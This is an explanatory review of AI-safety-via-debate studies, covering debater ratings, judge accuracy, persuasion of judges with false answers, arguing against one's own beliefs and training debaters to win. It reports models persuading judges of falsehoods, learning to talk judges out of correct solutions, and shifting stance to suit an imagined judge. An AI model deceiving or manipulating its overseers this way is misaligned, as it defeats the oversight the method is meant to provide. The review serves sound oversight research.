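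The five *closed* tasks, which have no hidden text, are MMLU, GPQA, TruthfulQA, GSM8K and PrOntoQA. GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems whose answers here are short computer programs. PrOntoQA is a set of artificial logic puzzles, and the false answer to each is a correct chain of reasoning with some statements negated. The ninth task, MMMU, has college-level questions with images.

When a question had several wrong answers, Kenton and colleagues picked one at random, whereas Khan's team had picked the most tempting. A random wrong answer is usually harder to defend, so Kenton's debates probably favoured the true side more than Khan's did.

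In the main experiments, where Gemini Pro 1.5 argued both sides, three of the four judges were more accurate on extractive tasks after a debate than when they answered without the text. The exception was Gemma 7B, the weakest judge. On closed tasks, only GPT-3.5 gained significantly from a debate. Gemini Pro 1.0's result could have been chance, and Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 did better when they answered without a debate.

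### Ratings for five debaters

To compare debaters, the team ran cross-play debates among Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, Gemini Pro 1.5, and Gemini Pro 1.5 with best-of-4. Each debater wrote only an opening argument, so a liar never had to answer an objection. Irving and colleagues had based their hopes for debate on the rebuttals that this setup leaves out.

Gemini Pro 1.5 judged 512 of these debates, drawn equally from the datasets. Each pair of debaters had about 51 debates, compared with 582 in Khan's tournament. A win rate from 51 debates has a standard error of about seven percentage points. The rating formula uses 500 where the usual one uses 400, so a 100-point lead means winning 61% of debates instead of 64%.

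All five debaters had a higher rating when they argued for the correct answer, particularly on closed tasks. In Khan's tournament, this advantage grew with a debater's overall rating. Kenton and colleagues found that it grew only slightly on extractive tasks and showed no clear trend on closed ones.

Judges were also more accurate with higher-rated debaters on extractive tasks. On closed tasks, the debaters' ratings and the judge's accuracy with them varied less. Overall, the team described judge accuracy with stronger debaters as "marginally higher", a weaker effect than in earlier studies of QuALITY. They suggest that debaters matter more on extractive tasks because the judge can learn what the text says only from them. Giving Gemini Pro 1.5 four candidate arguments seemed to raise its rating but didn't significantly improve judge accuracy.

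On closed tasks, the debaters' ratings were close together and the truth advantage was relatively large, so the stronger debater probably lost most of the debates in which it argued for the false answer. It had a better chance on extractive tasks, where the ratings were further apart.

This depends on having a capable judge. The judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, was as strong as the best debater and could often work out the answer alone. Results were broadly similar with Gemini Pro 1.0 as the judge, although Gemma 7B did relatively better.

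The judge's mistakes on closed tasks also had different causes from those on QuALITY. The team read 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly, 12 on logic puzzles and 12 on TruthfulQA. In 11 of the logic debates the judge had made a logical error, often after the true side had correctly pointed out the flaw in the false side's argument. On TruthfulQA, half of the mistakes came from ambiguous questions that the false side had interpreted in its own favour. Poor debating by the true side explained only three of the 24 mistakes, whereas it had contributed to most of the human judges' mistakes in Khan's study. A better debater on the true side would therefore have changed few of these verdicts. But the debaters here were equally strong, and a much weaker true side might miss flaws that Gemini Pro 1.5 found as a debater.

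### When the debater chooses its own answer

A model in use would presumably argue for the answer it considers correct. To study this, Kenton and colleagues defined *open debate*, in which one debater, the protagonist, argues for the answer the same model gives when asked directly, and a second copy of the model argues for the other answer. They analysed existing debates from the protagonist's side instead of running new ones. The protagonist had the correct answer on 88% of extractive questions, 84% of closed questions and 71% of questions with images.

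Kenton and colleagues compared open debate with *open consultancy*, in which a single model argues for its own choice without an opponent. In consultancy, judges were about as likely to believe the model when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, judges rejected the model's wrong choices much more often, though they also rejected somewhat more of its correct ones.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how often the protagonist is right. On extractive tasks, a judge who always believed the protagonist would be right 88% of the time. To match that, a judge who rejects 5% of the protagonist's correct choices must catch 37% of its wrong ones, and a judge who rejects 10% must catch 73%. With images, where the protagonist is wrong more often, the judge would need to catch only 12% and 24%, respectively. This helps explain why judges were more accurate overall with open consultancy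 on extractive tasks, while on the other tasks the strongest judge did about equally well with either method.

However, high accuracy that comes from trusting a model is weak evidence that the oversight method works. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary method in which the judge believes whatever the model chooses to argue. On a sample of GSM8K problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct side more than 90% of the time, so this method would score very well without any oversight. It is therefore more useful to measure how judges respond when the model chooses the wrong side.

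When the protagonist is wrong in an open debate, a copy of the same model argues the true side. The two debaters are equal in general capability, but the one on the true side has to defend an answer it would have rejected. Even so, it often persuaded the judge.

### GPT-4o near the bottom of the table

Eight months before that benchmark, the same three researchers published *Inference-Only Debate Experiments Using Math Problems* (Panickssery, Pallavi Sudhir and Kaunismaa, 2024), a cross-play study with a wider range of models. "Inference-only" means that they prompted existing models without training them to debate. They took 100 mathematics questions from GSM8K and generated a wrong answer with a worked solution for each. Seven debaters met in a round robin of single-turn debates, and the researchers used Kenton's method to rate the debaters separately under each of four judges. The table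 gives each debater's place in the rankings.

| Debater | Llama 2 7B judging | Llama 3 8B judging | GPT-3.5 Turbo judging | GPT-4o judging | Average place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 3.75 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4.25 |
| Llama 2 7B | 3 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 5.75 |
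| GPT-4o | 7 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6.25 |

Both OpenAI judges ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo first, while one ranked the far more capable GPT-4o fifth and the other ranked it sixth. Both Llama judges ranked GPT-4o last. On average, GPT-4o ranked below even Llama 2 7B, the weakest model in the study by general capability. Three of the four judges also ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet below its predecessor, Claude 3 Sonnet.

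Some of this order is probably noise, because there were only 100 questions. If two debaters argued each question once, the win rate between them would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, enough to swap neighbouring places. GPT-4o's low place is less likely to be noise, because it ranked low with all four judges. But the judges probably read the same arguments, in which case a chance run of bad arguments from GPT-4o would have hurt it with all of them.

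Panickssery and colleagues also published each debater's win rate against every other debater. They didn't split these rates by true and false answers, so the study can't show how often a stronger debater won while arguing for a false answer. Judges didn't become more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. They were only slightly more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and not consistently more accurate than when they answered alone.

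### Why a capable model might rank last

One possible reason is that GPT-4o argued badly for false answers because it could see that they were false. Suppose a model wins 60% of its debates with the true answer but only 10% with the false one. Its overall win rate is 35%, which would rank it near the bottom of most tables despite its skill in arguing for the truth. A weaker model might miss the mistake in a false solution and so defend it with more conviction. Khan and colleagues had seen debaters concede when they had the false answer. Kenton and colleagues warn that training for honesty may hamper a dishonest debater, and suggest repeating their experiments with models trained only to be helpful. This explanation would also fit Claude 3.5 Sonnet's place below Claude 3 Sonnet. Separate win rates for true and false answers would test it directly.

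Panickssery and colleagues point to another possibility, that judges prefer arguments from models like themselves. GPT-3.5 Turbo sided most often with its own arguments, and Llama 2 7B with those of the larger Llama 2 13B. Both OpenAI judges ranked Llama 2 7B last, but the Llama judges didn't. Kenton and colleagues suspected something similar when both of their Gemini judges gave GPT-3.5 lower ratings than its capability would suggest. In the table, though, GPT-4o ranked its own arguments fifth, and both Llama judges ranked Llama 3 8B lower than the OpenAI judges did. A preference for similar models could explain some of the disagreement between judges, but not why they all ranked GPT-4o so low.

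It's also possible that the judge solved the problem itself and paid little attention to the debate. If it ignored the debaters, and each debater had the true answer half of the time, every debater would win about 50% of its debates and the ranking would be mostly chance. Kenton and colleagues found that asking judges to reason step by step before their verdict made no difference or lowered their accuracy, perhaps because the judges relied on their own reasoning instead of a stronger debater's. Judges disregarding the debate could explain why a table is scrambled, but again not why GPT-4o ranks low with every judge.

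Reluctance to defend a false answer therefore seems the most likely main cause, with noise and the judges' preferences adding to it. If so, the results don't show that a debater as capable as GPT-4o would be harmless on the false side, since another model could be equally capable and willing to deceive. The results also show the risk of choosing "strong" and "weak" debaters by general capability. A researcher who paired GPT-4o with GPT-3.5 Turbo in this setting would have expected GPT-4o to have the advantage, but with these judges GPT-3.5 Turbo would have had it.

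### The benchmark of 2025

For their later benchmark, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used another 100 GSM8K questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The debaters were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek V3 without one. The prompt told debaters to argue for their assigned answer whether or not they believed it, and to look for an interpretation of the question that would make that answer correct.

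Their main measure compares the score that a model earns by arguing for the true answer with the score it earns by arguing for the false one. In the version they used for the results, this equals

$$2(p_T - p_F)$$

where *p*ₜ is the probability that the judge gives to the true answer when the model argues for it, and *p*_F is the probability that the judge gives to the false answer when the model argues for that instead. The measure was between 1.37 and 1.42 for debate, which means that a model gained 68 to 71 percentage points of the judge's belief by having the true answer. When the judge heard no arguments at all, the difference was already 62 points. Most of the advantage for the truth therefore came from the judge's own ability to solve the problem, and debate added only a little. With consultancy, the difference fell to between 14 and 18 points.

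In contrast to the 2024 study, they found that stronger debaters had a larger truth advantage, which they present as a reproduction of Khan's result. The support is weak because they tested only five debaters and didn't use cross-play ratings to measure strength. Instead, they averaged each model's scores with true and false answers, weighted toward the higher score. If two models have the same simple average, the one with the larger truth advantage is therefore rated stronger, so some of the correlation is built into the calculation.

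### Eleven models on exam questions

The clearest evidence on mismatched debaters in these subjects comes from *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (Cao and Zhao, 2025), although the paper proposed debate for another purpose, to test models whose scores on ordinary exams might reflect memorised answers. The study used 50 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with the multiple-choice options removed. One model defended the official answer. Its opponent was told that this answer was wrong and had to propose and defend another. GPT-4o read at least two rounds, then either named a winner or asked for another round. If there was no winner after five rounds, the defender won, which favoured the true side.

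Eleven models each debated every other model in both roles on all 50 questions, for a total of 5,500 debates. When Llama 3.1 8B defended the official answer against DeepSeek V3, it won only 22% of the time, so DeepSeek V3 won 78% of these debates with an answer that the dataset counts as false. Mistral 7B won only 10% of its debates for the official answer against DeepSeek V3.

Cao and Zhao see Mistral 7B's result as a sign that debate reveals real competence, since the weaker model lost even when it was given the correct answer. The same result is alarming for anyone who wants to use debate to find the truth. DeepSeek V3 won 88% of its debates against Llama 3.1 8B when it defended the official answer, but averaged over both assignments of sides, the judge chose the official answer in just 55% of the debates between these two models. GPT-4o had scored 72% when it answered the same questions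 by itself in the original multiple-choice format.

Under the usual Elo formula, these win rates imply that DeepSeek V3 led Llama 3.1 8B by about 283 points, far more than the two models' average advantage from having the true answer, which was about 63 points. The estimate of that advantage has a standard error of nearly 50 points because there were only 50 debates in each role. The official answers may also contain mistakes. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later study of code, logic and mathematics problems, found that machine-generated labels in other datasets were often wrong. But mistaken labels would have to be very common to explain a 78% win rate for the false side.

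This seems to conflict with the ratings from Kenton's closed tasks, where the truth advantage was relatively large and the debaters' ratings were close together. One likely reason is the very large gap between the opponents here, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.1 8B. Another is that the attacking model could choose the wrong answer it found easiest to defend, whereas Kenton's debaters had to defend one that someone else had picked. Telling models that the official answer was wrong may also have made them less reluctant to attack it.

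That last difference could explain why capable models ranked much higher here than in the GSM8K study. DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the top two places in both exam accuracy and debate wins, and the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.89 across all eleven models. The rankings matched less closely among models of similar ability. GPT-4o was third in accuracy but fifth in debate, even with itself as the judge, and Mixtral 8×7B was tenth in accuracy but seventh in debate.

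Cao and Zhao also checked whether the ranking depended on the judge by testing four of the debaters with seven judges. Six judges produced the same order. The seventh, Mistral 7B, usually failed to give a verdict in the required format, so the program awarded the debate to the defender. As in Khan's tournament, the differences between debaters were smaller with a weaker judge. With GPT-4o mini judging, Mistral Large won 233 of its 300 debates and Mistral 7B won 61, but with Llama 3.1 8B judging, they won 167 and 127.

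In a final experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the test questions themselves. This raised its exam accuracy from 50% to 82%, higher than that of any of the eleven original models, but did not make it better at debating. Its overall win rate against DeepSeek V3 went from 17% to 16%. It also won only 46% of its debates against the original version of itself, though there were too few questions to tell whether it had become worse.

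## Persuasive style and sincere belief as sources of strength

In 2025, two groups of researchers studied sources of debating strength that have little to do with knowledge. One gave the false side a more forceful style than the true side, and the other compared debaters arguing for and against what they believed. Both studies are relevant to a strong debater with the false answer, which may argue forcefully but often has to defend an answer it would reject.

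### A neutral truth against a forceful falsehood

In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) used questions from TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions. For each question, a model wrote a factual explanation of the correct answer. The same model, with a different prompt, wrote an emotional and confident case for a wrong one. The model then acted as judge: it read both texts in random order, chose the one it considered correct, gave a one-sentence reason and rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

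They repeated this with five open models: Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion), Granite 3.2 (8 billion), Phi-4 (14 billion) and Qwen (14 billion). Each side's word limit ran from 30 to 300 in steps of 30.

Since one model wrote both sides, the gap between the debaters came entirely from their instructions. The false side had to advocate unwaveringly, without expressing doubt or mentioning opposing evidence, while the true side had to stay objective and avoid persuasive techniques. Each side wrote only once, so the true side could not reply to the false side's claims.

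Kenton's cross-play debates also left out rebuttals, but both debaters were trying to win. Agarwal and Khanna's set-up is closer to consultancy for the false answer, with a short factual note attached. It suits the situation they had in mind, where a model collects information from the web and finds a sober page contradicting a strident one. It is much weaker evidence about a debate in which a weak but determined opponent defends the truth.

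### Weighting errors by confidence

Agarwal and Khanna call the share of questions on which the judge chooses the false answer the *persuasion override rate*. They also wanted to know how sure the judge was when it made these mistakes, so they defined a confidence-weighted version:

$$\text{CW-POR} = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i c_i}$$

Here *w*ᵢ is 1 if the judge chose the false answer to question *i* and 0 if it chose the true one, and *c*ᵢ is the judge's confidence in that verdict. To calculate the confidence, the experimenters divide the judge's own rating by five and multiply the result by a probability. This is the higher of the two probabilities that the model assigns to "Answer A" and "Answer B" as alternative endings to the judge's prompt.

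Agarwal and Khanna illustrate this with a question about what happens if a penny dropped from the top of the Empire State Building hits you. The true side explains that air resistance makes the penny harmless, and the false side insists that it would be deadly. The judge picks the false side, rates its confidence at 4 out of 5, and gives its preferred ending a probability of 0.92, for a combined confidence of 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736.

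Suppose the penny is one of four questions and the judge gets the other three right, using invented numbers for those three. The plain override rate is 25%. If the judge's combined confidence was 0.9 on each of the other three, the weighted rate is 0.736 / (0.736 + 2.7), or 21%. If it was 0.5 on each, the weighted rate is 33%. The weighted rate can therefore rise because the judge's confidence in its correct verdicts falls, even if its mistakes and its confidence in them stay the same.

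The second number is also flawed because it is the higher of the two probabilities, regardless of which answer the judge wrote. A judge that writes "B" but assigns a 90% probability to the ending "Answer A" would count as 90% confident, although the two signals contradict each other. Even without this flaw, models' confidence is a poor guide. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo was consistently overconfident as a judge, whereas their human judges were underconfident.

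### Differences among the five models

Agarwal and Khanna plot the weighted rates as curves and bars. The table gives the main patterns they describe for each model.

| Model | Weighted rate as the word limit rises | Questions with the higher weighted rate | Confidence when the judge is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Falls to a low at about 90–120 words, higher again at 300 | Non-adversarial | Declines with length |
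| Mistral 7B | Falls, then climbs again beyond 120 words | Adversarial, slightly | About as steady as when it is right |
| Granite 3.2 8B | Falls to a low at about 90–120 words, higher again at 300 | Non-adversarial | About as steady as when it is right |
| Phi-4 14B | Stays comparatively low and steady beyond 120 words | Non-adversarial | Self-rating stays fairly high |
| Qwen 14B | Falls at about 90–120 words | Adversarial, slightly | Declines with length |

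The models do not rank simply by size. Phi-4, one of the two largest, resisted long false arguments comparatively well, but it still rated its confidence fairly high when it was wrong.

Agarwal and Khanna suggest that very short answers give the judge too little detail to tell the two sides apart, while long ones obscure the detail with rhetoric. The prompts may explain part of the rise at greater lengths. Both sides had the same word limit, but the true side was also instructed to be concise, so a 300-word limit probably benefited the false side more. Khan's model judges had also preferred longer arguments.

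TruthfulQA uses the label "adversarial" for questions meant to be trickier. Three of the five models had higher weighted rates on the non-adversarial questions, which surprised Agarwal and Khanna. They wonder whether models respond more cautiously when a question looks like a trick.

The weighted rate also varied by topic. It was high on science and on questions where similar names are easily confused. In one of these, the judge had to identify a historic Spanish football club whose name begins with "Real". The answer was Real Unión, but the false side said it was Real Madrid. The rate was low on finance, where the false side claimed that a stock that had risen for years would keep rising. The judge probably knew the claim about the stock was wrong but was less sure about the club. Some of these categories contain few questions, so their rates are uncertain.

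The largest problem is that Agarwal and Khanna had no baseline. They didn't run the same questions with two neutral sides, two persuasive sides, or no arguments at all. Some of the "overrides" must be questions the judge would have got wrong anyway, but we can't tell how many. Each model also judged only its own arguments, so a high override rate could mean that the model argues falsehoods well or that it judges badly. Agarwal and Khanna conclude that even small models can write false arguments that override the truth, but they showed this only for judges as small as the debaters.

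Other research suggests that forceful style matters less when a judge compares two answers side by side. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), models that received a casual, assertive objection to their answer switched to the objector's answer 84.5% of the time, in many cases wrongly. When models were instead shown the same kind of disagreement as two answers to compare, they chose the objector's answer 43.6% of the time, and were 24.6 percentage points more likely to choose it when the original answer was wrong.

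One-sided persuasion is more dangerous. According to A*STAR Research, from Singapore's science agency, GPT-4o's accuracy on knowledge questions fell from 55.85% to 27.32% after three turns of misleading persuasion. Training on both misleading and corrective persuasion can reduce this weakness. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy under misleading persuasion from 4.21% to 76.54%, and the model still accepted valid corrections.

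### Belief as distinct from truth

In Agarwal and Khanna's experiment, as in most debate experiments, the false side defended a statement that the experimenters knew to be wrong. But a debater may sincerely believe the wrong answer it defends, because it misread a story or made a mistake in a calculation. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, a 2025 workshop paper by Carro and colleagues, separates arguing insincerely from being wrong by using questions with no correct answer, so that a debater can argue against its belief but not against the truth.

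Carro and colleagues assembled 145 scenarios, most of them moral dilemmas. In one, a scientist realises that the military will probably use her creation for mass destruction and must decide whether to continue the project. The researchers asked GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash what they would do in each scenario, requiring a clear stance in no more than 50 words. They asked each model every question six times and treated a stable answer as the model's prior belief.

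They measured stability with entropy:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

where *p*ₖ is the share of a model's replies that fall into category *k*. The three categories are the two possible stances and a refusal to choose. Six identical replies give 0, and an even split among the three gives about 1.10. The averages were very low, from 0.011 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.021 for o3. GPT-4o's least stable scenario scored 0.45, which is what one dissenting reply in six would produce. For o3 the highest score was 1.01, equivalent to a split of three, two and one, so on that scenario it had no settled view.

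Consistent answers are only weak evidence of belief. A model could give the same answer every time because it learned in training what a respectable answer sounds like. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their method is relatively weak and that researchers haven't agreed on a better one.

### Ratings for and against belief

Every pair of models debated each of the 145 scenarios twice in each of two formats, swapping stances the second time. In simultaneous debates, both sides wrote at once, and in sequential debates, the second debater read the first one's argument before writing its own. Another language model judged which stance was right.

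| Debater | Elo rating, simultaneous debates | Elo rating, sequential debates |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 111 | 108 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | −35 | −60 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −88 | −54 |

Carro and colleagues split each model's rating by whether it argued for or against its prior belief. All four models had higher ratings when they argued for their belief.

Models differed in how much worse they did when they argued against their beliefs. In sequential debates, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 had nearly identical ratings when they argued for what they believed, but Claude fell well behind overall because it lost much more when it argued against its beliefs. Therefore, o3 was the study's best debater largely because it could defend positions it didn't hold.

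By contrast, GPT-4o did clearly better than Gemini 2.0 Flash when both argued for their beliefs in sequential debates, but its poor results when arguing against its beliefs lowered its overall rating. This fits the earlier suggestion that GPT-4o ranked low on mathematics problems because it argued badly for answers it could identify as false. The support is indirect, because moral dilemmas are very different from arithmetic.

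A large enough gap in strength between debaters can outweigh the handicap of arguing against one's own belief. In simultaneous debates, o3 beat Gemini 2.0 Flash 80% of the time. It argued once for its belief and once against it in each pair of debates, so its overall win rate is the average of its rates on the two sides. If the published figure covers all the debates, o3 must have won at least 60% of those in which it argued against its belief, even if it won every debate in which it argued for it. The same calculation gives a minimum of 38% against GPT-4o, which o3 beat 69% of the time, and 22% against Claude Sonnet 4, which it beat 61% of the time. Both of these minimums are below 50%, so they don't show whether o3 won most of the debates in which it argued against its belief.

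### Better arguments that lose

Carro and colleagues also compared the arguments outside the debates. For each model and scenario, they took three arguments for the model's belief and three against it. GPT-5-chat, which wasn't told which side each argument supported, chose between them on relevance, clarity and use of evidence. On all three criteria, it preferred the arguments against the model's belief. Those arguments also contained more attacks on the opponent.

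So the models argued better, by these measures, for the positions they won with less often. Carro and colleagues compare this to lying in people, which takes more mental effort and often produces longer, more elaborate stories that could pass for better arguments. They add that the comparison may not hold for AI systems.

A simpler explanation is that the judge already favored some stances. The comparison measured which argument was clearer or better supported, while the debate judge had to decide which stance was right. In simultaneous debates on the same scenario, the judge chose the same stance in 84.5% of its verdicts on average, even though the debaters and their arguments changed. If the judge and the debaters share many moral views, as chat models with similar training probably do, a debater arguing for its own belief is usually arguing for the judge's belief too, and would win more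 often without being more convincing. A debater arguing against the judge's view would have to cite more evidence and attack the opposing case harder, and might still lose.

Scenarios where the two debaters hold different beliefs would help separate these explanations. Both would argue for what they believe in one debate and against it in the other, so neither would be more sincere than its opponent, and any consistent preference for one stance would come from the judge or the question. The split ratings pool all the scenarios, so they can't show which explanation is right.

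Carro and colleagues found that models win less often when they argue against their stated views, before a judge that may share those views. They take this as support for the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, which goes too far. The debate questions had no correct answers, so the results can't show that the truth tends to win.

### Speaking second

Each pairing produced 290 sequential debates, so the second speaker should have won about 145 if order made no difference. It won far more than that in every pairing except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. The second speaker can read and answer its opponent's argument in each round, and its final argument goes unanswered.

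The design may have exaggerated the effect. The first debater chose its stance after Carro and colleagues had described to it a judge whose views conflicted with its own. The models often switched to the stance this judge would like, but rarely switched without such a description. The instructions for the actual judge don't mention these views, so the first debater may often have taken a stance that neither it nor the judge would otherwise have favoured, and left the more popular one to the second. The researchers reversed the order and the stances together, but this doesn't remove the problem, because the same stance opens both debates.

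Still, GPT-4 had shown a similar tendency earlier, when *Debatrix* (2024) used it to judge competitive debates among four teams. It always chose one of the two teams that spoke in the second half, usually the last. *Debatrix* suggests that the last speaker seems more convincing because it refutes the others without being refuted itself. Judges can also have preferences unrelated to speaking order. In *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024), GPT-3.5 kept favouring the side that supported the motion even after the researchers shuffled the labels.

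Speaking first can also be an advantage. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In 72 verdicts on debates where the researchers had not introduced a bias, the figures were 75% and 32%. This larger gap is equivalent to about 320 Elo points (95% confidence interval roughly 140 to 490), which is more than the 199 points between o3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash in Carro's simultaneous debates, although the judges and questions were different.

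Speaking order can therefore decide a debate between quite unequal models, and researchers cannot assume in advance which position it will favour. If the stronger debater always spoke last, they could mistake the benefit of its position for skill. For this reason, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from the same lead author as the 2025 study, uses only simultaneous debates.

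### When the false side believes its answer

If a strong debater argues less effectively for a false answer because it doesn't believe it, that protection against the false side winning disappears when the debater mistakenly thinks the answer is true. The weak debater's belief matters too, because a weak model assigned the correct answer may think it's wrong.

Suppose a strong debater is rated 150 points above a weak one when both argue sincerely, and that arguing against its own belief lowers either debater's rating by 200 points. These numbers are invented for illustration and leave out any advantage from the truth itself, such as better evidence.

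| What the strong debater believes | What the weak debater believes | Strong debater's wins with the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| The true answer | The true answer | 43% |
| The true answer | The false answer | 70% |
| The false answer | The true answer | 70% |
| The false answer | The false answer | 88% |

The weak debater usually wins with the truth only in the first row. The last row is the most worrying for oversight because when a stronger model gets a question wrong, a weaker model often does too. On those questions, the stronger debater argues for a false answer it believes, while the weaker debater argues for a true answer it doubts.

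The truth advantages that Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues measured may partly be belief advantages. A capable debater usually knows which answer is correct, so in most of their debates the debater arguing for the correct answer also believed it. Khan and colleagues found that the truth advantage grew with persuasiveness. This could partly be because better debaters read the story more accurately, and so more often believed the correct answer when they argued for it. Recording each debater's own answer before the debate, as Carro and colleagues did, and using questions with known answers would separate the effect of belief from the effect of truth.

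A debater can also lack the handicap because it argues equally well for anything. In Carro's sequential debates, o3 came closer to this than Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4o. Much of the handicap in other models may come from training that rewards honesty. In the 2026 study, Carro and colleagues required each debater to keep to a consistent line because they expected models with this training to drift towards a shared position. A developer who rewarded a model for winning on whichever side it was given would work against that training. Even an ordinary prompt to persuade can make the models abandon a belief they had stated six times in a row, as their readiness to adopt the imagined judge's views shows.

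## Debaters trained to win

Rewarding a model for winning, whichever answer it has to defend, could remove the handicap of arguing against its own belief. It could also teach the model to find better evidence and spot more mistakes, which would help it when defending the true answer. Experiments from 2024 to 2026 suggest training does both. In reading comprehension, judges became slightly more accurate as training made the debaters more persuasive. In mathematics, one team's debaters learned to talk the judge out of correct solutions, while another team avoided this by limiting how much the critic could write. None of these teams reported how often a trained debater with the false answer beats an untrained one with the true answer.

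### Training a small model on its own debates

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported the first significant gain in judge accuracy from training debaters. Earlier, at Anthropic, Ansh Radhakrishnan had used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to teach Claude to debate in a single turn, but this did not make judges significantly more accurate.

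Arnesen's team used a version of Llama 3 8B adapted to read whole stories. As in Khan's tournament, the questions came from QuALITY and the judge couldn't see the stories. Each debater wrote an opening speech before reading its opponent's, and a second speech afterward.

In the first stage of training, the model learned to imitate 2,574 speeches from earlier debates. People wrote 564 of them for Michael and colleagues' study, and the rest came from Khan and colleagues' GPT-4-Turbo debater with 32 candidate arguments.

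The second stage used a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs to make the better one in each pair more likely. To produce the pairs, the model debated a copy of itself and wrote two alternative speeches at each of one side's turns, so the debate branched into four endings. Each speech's score was the judge's final confidence in that side, averaged over the endings that included the speech.

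Standard DPO records only which speech was better. The variant also takes account of how much better it was. If two speeches lead to confidences *C*₀ and *C*₁, the model learns to prefer the first with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma (C_0 - C_1)}}$$

where *γ* was 7 for debate. If the first speech leads to 70% confidence and the second to 50%, the target is 80% instead of 100%.

This training had two rounds, each of which added 7,512 pairs from debates on 1,252 questions. The model practised both sides of every question and the experimenters never used the answer key, so the training rewarded a good defence of a false answer as much as a good defence of a true one.

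The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which Arnesen and colleagues had trained further on human verdicts from the two earlier studies. Without this training, it sided with consultants 72% of the time, although they were right half the time, and its stated confidence was unreliable.

### A win rate that needs only a small edge

The experimenters used 433 new questions to test versions of the model saved at different points in training. The version trained only by imitation won 31% of the time against the other versions, and the final version won 67%. The final version beat the imitation-only version 82.5% of the time. In self-play, the judge was four percentage points more accurate with the final version.

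The lopsided results in Khan's tournament implied that the stronger debater had won most of its debates for the false answer. The 82.5% win rate doesn't imply this, because Arnesen and colleagues counted wins differently. Two debaters argued each question twice, swapping answers, and the winner was the one with the higher average judge confidence over both debates. Suppose the judge has 95% confidence in the trained debater when it argues for the truth and 10% when it argues for the falsehood. The average is 52.5%, so the trained debater wins the question even though the judge rejected its false answer. In principle, it could have won 82.5% of the questions without ever persuading the judge of a falsehood.

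A rough calculation suggests that training made the model much better at arguing the false side. A win rate of 82.5% corresponds to a lead of about 269 Elo points. Judge accuracy in self-play averaged 77%, and around that level a rise of four percentage points adds about 40 points to the truth advantage. Taken at face value, these figures mean that training raised the model's true-side rating by about 290 points and its false-side rating by about 250. The trained model would then win 58% of its debates for the false answer against the version that had only learned by imitation. That percentage is probably too high, because averaging two debates turns a small difference in skill into a large difference in wins. Still, training seems to have strengthened the true side only slightly more than the false side.

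The trained debaters also argued in ways that would help a judge. They quoted 96% more words from the stories than the model trained only by imitation. An untrained GPT-4o ranked the debaters almost exactly as the trained judge did (a correlation of 0.98), so the debaters had not simply learned to suit one judge.

Consultants trained in the same way went from persuading the judge 36% of the time to about half, but the judge became no more accurate. In the final consultant's second speech, 98% of the quoted material repeated its first speech. The consultant's success also carried over less well to GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.51). The researchers suggest that an opponent discourages such habits during training, since empty claims look worse beside a speech with better evidence.

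### Two cases side by side

To find out why debate helps, Arnesen and colleagues compared it with three forms of consultancy. In single consultancy, the judge read one side's case. In ensembled consultancy, the judge assessed a case for each answer separately, and the experimenters combined the two assessments. In double consultancy, the judge read both cases together, but neither consultant had seen the other's.

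The table gives judge accuracy averaged over all versions of the model. It also splits the questions by which answer the model defended when given the choice. The model chose the correct answer on 66% of them.

| Condition | All questions | Model chose the correct answer | Model chose the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
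| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Most of the improvement over single consultancy came from showing the judge both cases. Letting the debaters answer each other added only two percentage points, and even that gain may have come from the consultants writing worse speeches, because they had trained to persuade a judge without an opponent. In a separate test, judges were as accurate after one-turn debates, which leave no room for replies, as after two-turn debates.

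The second speeches did contain apparent rebuttals. In one debate about why a family is travelling through space, one side quotes a relative's plan to build a community and the other quotes a grandfather boasting about money. Each then accuses the other of misinterpreting its quotation, in nearly the same words, so a judge who hasn't read the story learns little from the exchange.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reached a similar result on code and logic problems in 2026. Most of the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals neither improved nor worsened the verdicts.

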